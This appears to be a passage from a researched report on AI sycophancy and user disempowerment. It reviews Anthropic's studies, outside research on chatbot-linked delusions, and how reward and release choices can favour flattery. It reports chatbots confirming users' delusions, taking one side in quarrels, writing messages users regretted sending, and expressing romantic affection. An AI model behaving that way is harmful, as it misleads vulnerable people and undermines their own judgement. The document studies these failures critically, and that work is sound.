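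The researchers counted a conversation as disempowering if it led a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really hers, or act against her values. Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates all three with a user who asks whether her partner is manipulative. Claude could confirm her suspicion without question (reality distortion), tell her to prioritise protecting herself over communicating (value judgement distortion), or write an angry message that she sends unchanged and later regrets (action distortion).

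A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the rest. To protect privacy, they worked from automatically written summaries of groups of similar conversations. The table gives approximate rates.

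| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance or had a divine identity, often using words such as "CONFIRMED". Across the moderate and severe cases, Claude most often validated what the user already believed, and rarely made things up outright. Most users asked for this validation and built on it, and their claims usually grew as the conversation went on.

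Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8%. In software development, the most common use of Claude, the rate was below 1%. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

Severe cases are so rare that small errors by the automatic rater could change the results considerably. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly gave the severe rating for reality distortion to 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, about two-thirds of the severe cases in the table would be false alarms. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater that called every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. The first filter also erred in the other direction, discarding about 10% of the conversations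 it should have kept. Sharma, McCain and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

The term "potential" also covers some conversations that may have helped the user. The scale rates action distortion as moderate when a user regularly hands over significant decisions or actions. For example, someone who struggles to write to an estranged brother might ask Claude for a draft and get a letter that expresses exactly what he meant.

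The researchers found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's suggestions and seemed to regret it. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and later told it "it wasn't me". The researchers regard these rates as a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so, though the true rates could be lower if some of the conversations counted were false alarms.

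Even rare problems can affect many people. The researchers calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. This estimate assumes that the assistant and its users resemble Claude and its users, but the researchers expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

### How users rated these conversations

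The researchers ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise just because people enjoy personal conversations more than technical ones.

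When users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, the proportion of positive ratings fell below average. Part of this reversal follows from the definition, because the classifier's criteria included expressions of regret. When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the proportion remained above average. A user who still believes a conspiracy theory, for example, has no reason to give a negative rating to an assistant that confirmed it.

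This pattern, found in ratings from a different company's users, supports OpenAI's view that thumbs ratings can favour agreement. It is limited evidence of what people want, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. A reward based on these ratings would still have favoured the conversations that worried the researchers.

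The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any model. Some of it could come from changes in which conversations people rate. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include 50 with such potential and 500 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halved the complaints, the same 50 would make up 6.7% of rated conversations instead of 5%.

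### Does Anthropic's reward model favour disempowerment?

The researchers also tested a reward model (they call it a preference model) of the kind Anthropic uses to train Claude. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a user might, for example, ask for a moral verdict or for confirmation of a doubtful claim. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which of them were disempowering. Finally, the researchers applied best-of-N sampling with the reward model.

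This barely changed how often disempowering replies occurred. In terms of the theorem on best-of-N sampling, the covariance between a reply's rank and whether it was disempowering was close to zero. Unlike the thumbs ratings, the reward model therefore didn't clearly favor disempowering replies, but it did little to discourage them either. Training Claude on this reward alone would probably leave the rate of such replies roughly unchanged.

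The effect may differ between prompts, as it did in Shapira and colleagues' tests. The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. Such random errors would make any real relationship between reward and disempowerment look weaker. Because the researchers chose prompts to cause trouble, the results show more about what the reward favours than about what happens in ordinary use.

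### Sycophancy when people ask what to do

Anthropic measured sycophancy more directly in a later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept only one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

An automatic classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typically, Claude agreed that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped a user read romantic interest into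 ordinary friendliness.

These rates can't be compared with the much higher ones that Cheng and colleagues reported, because their choice of prompts and way of counting made high rates more likely. Anthropic's sample covers whatever people asked, including many questions that offer little opportunity for flattery.

Anthropic suggests that Claude is more sycophantic in conversations about relationships partly because users object more often. Users challenged Claude in 21% of these conversations, against an average of 15% in other areas. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with a challenge and 9% of those without one. However, if challenges had the same effect in every area, the additional challenges would raise the sycophancy rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel,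 or from challenges having a much stronger effect in this area. The classifier's criteria may also exaggerate the effect of challenges, because they count failing to hold a position as sycophancy, and this can happen only when a user disputes that position.

Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations based on how users had pressed Claude to agree. During training, Claude produced two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for its models. Users' approval was therefore not a direct part of the reward.

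To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic and had newer versions continue them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Claude Mythos Preview also did better than earlier models, and both models were also less sycophantic in other areas of personal advice.

Many other things changed between these models, and Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data. Choosing conversations in which older versions had failed may also make those versions look worse than they would in a fresh sample. The post doesn't report how often the newer models disagreed with users who were right, so some of the improvement could come from the models disagreeing more often whether or not the user was right.

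### What outside researchers have seen

Anthropic carried out both of these studies, at least in part, on its own product, and its own models did the rating. In 2026 it began letting some outsiders ask their own questions, giving three research groups access to an analysis tool. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May but saw only categories and percentages, not the text. Anthropic could review their findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not stop them from publishing inconvenient results.

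A group at Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These early results suggest why training on users' immediate reactions might make a model agreeable. They don't show whether Claude's warmth made users more positive, because cheerful users may also draw warmer replies.

A Stanford group found that users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced instead of copying it. These findings are more reassuring than those in *Who's in Charge?*, although they cover work of all kinds. The group also found that friction was common and often useful, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. Rewarding a model for conversations without complaints could therefore discourage some productive collaboration.

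Claude also sorted the conversations in these studies, and its answers depended on how the researchers worded their questions. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Outsiders can now choose what to ask, but they still can't check an individual answer against the conversation.

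Some users have given researchers their complete conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. The withdrawn GPT-4o update was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for logs that span months.

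The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled the messages. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 78% of a test sample. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures depend on a broad definition that includes summarising what the user just said, which a good listener might also do. The share of chatbot messages that attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas, 37.5%, is more informative.

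All 19 people had come forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them or a relative, and the researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion. The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show how common such conversations are or whether sycophancy caused the delusions. It does document how a chatbot can go along with a false belief for thousands of messages.

When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation then continued for more than twice as long as others. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may write more and express more affection. In either case, a developer who rewarded long conversations would risk training chatbots to express love for their users.

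### What developers say they reward

Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often say they do not optimise for time spent on their products. OpenAI's listed considerations for choosing rewards include correctness, helpfulness, safety, following its published rules for model behaviour and whether users like the replies, but not time spent. However, OpenAI's trials of new models measure patterns of use, and the company considers those trials when it decides what to release.

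Choosing between finished models is also a form of optimisation. Suppose a company trains two candidates without any reward for engagement, and one happens to flatter people more. If users spend more time with that one and the company releases it for that reason, users get a more flattering assistant. The effect could build up over several updates. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gives to usage when choosing a model, so outsiders can't tell whether this has happened to ChatGPT.

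After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure this. Return visits would be a poor measure, because people also return to an assistant they depend on, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that took their side. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had helped would be better, but it would still miss cases like those in Anthropic's records, where people adopted a false belief and continued to approve of the conversation.

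Anthropic says that Claude should speak as frankly as a brilliant friend and should not encourage excessive engagement. It also says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. But it considers reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient" to prevent disempowerment, because many users ask Claude to make their decisions for them. An assistant could make those decisions without flattering the user. Anthropic adds that its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time and may miss patterns that develop over many exchanges.

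All of these figures and aims come from the companies themselves. Each developer chooses the conversations, the definition of sycophancy and the grading model, so a fall in one company's rate can't be compared directly with another's. Good results on sycophancy tests also don't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship model, OpenAI makes the same point about finding no failures in its alignment tests.

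Courts may eventually obtain better evidence of whether developers trained chatbots for engagement. According to Moore and colleagues, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, among other things. A month later, 42 US state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers add safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The allegations are unproven, and proof that a chatbot harmed someone would not by itself show that its developer had trained it for engagement. If a court ordered a company to disclose its internal records of rewards, user trials and release decisions, those records could show whether it had.
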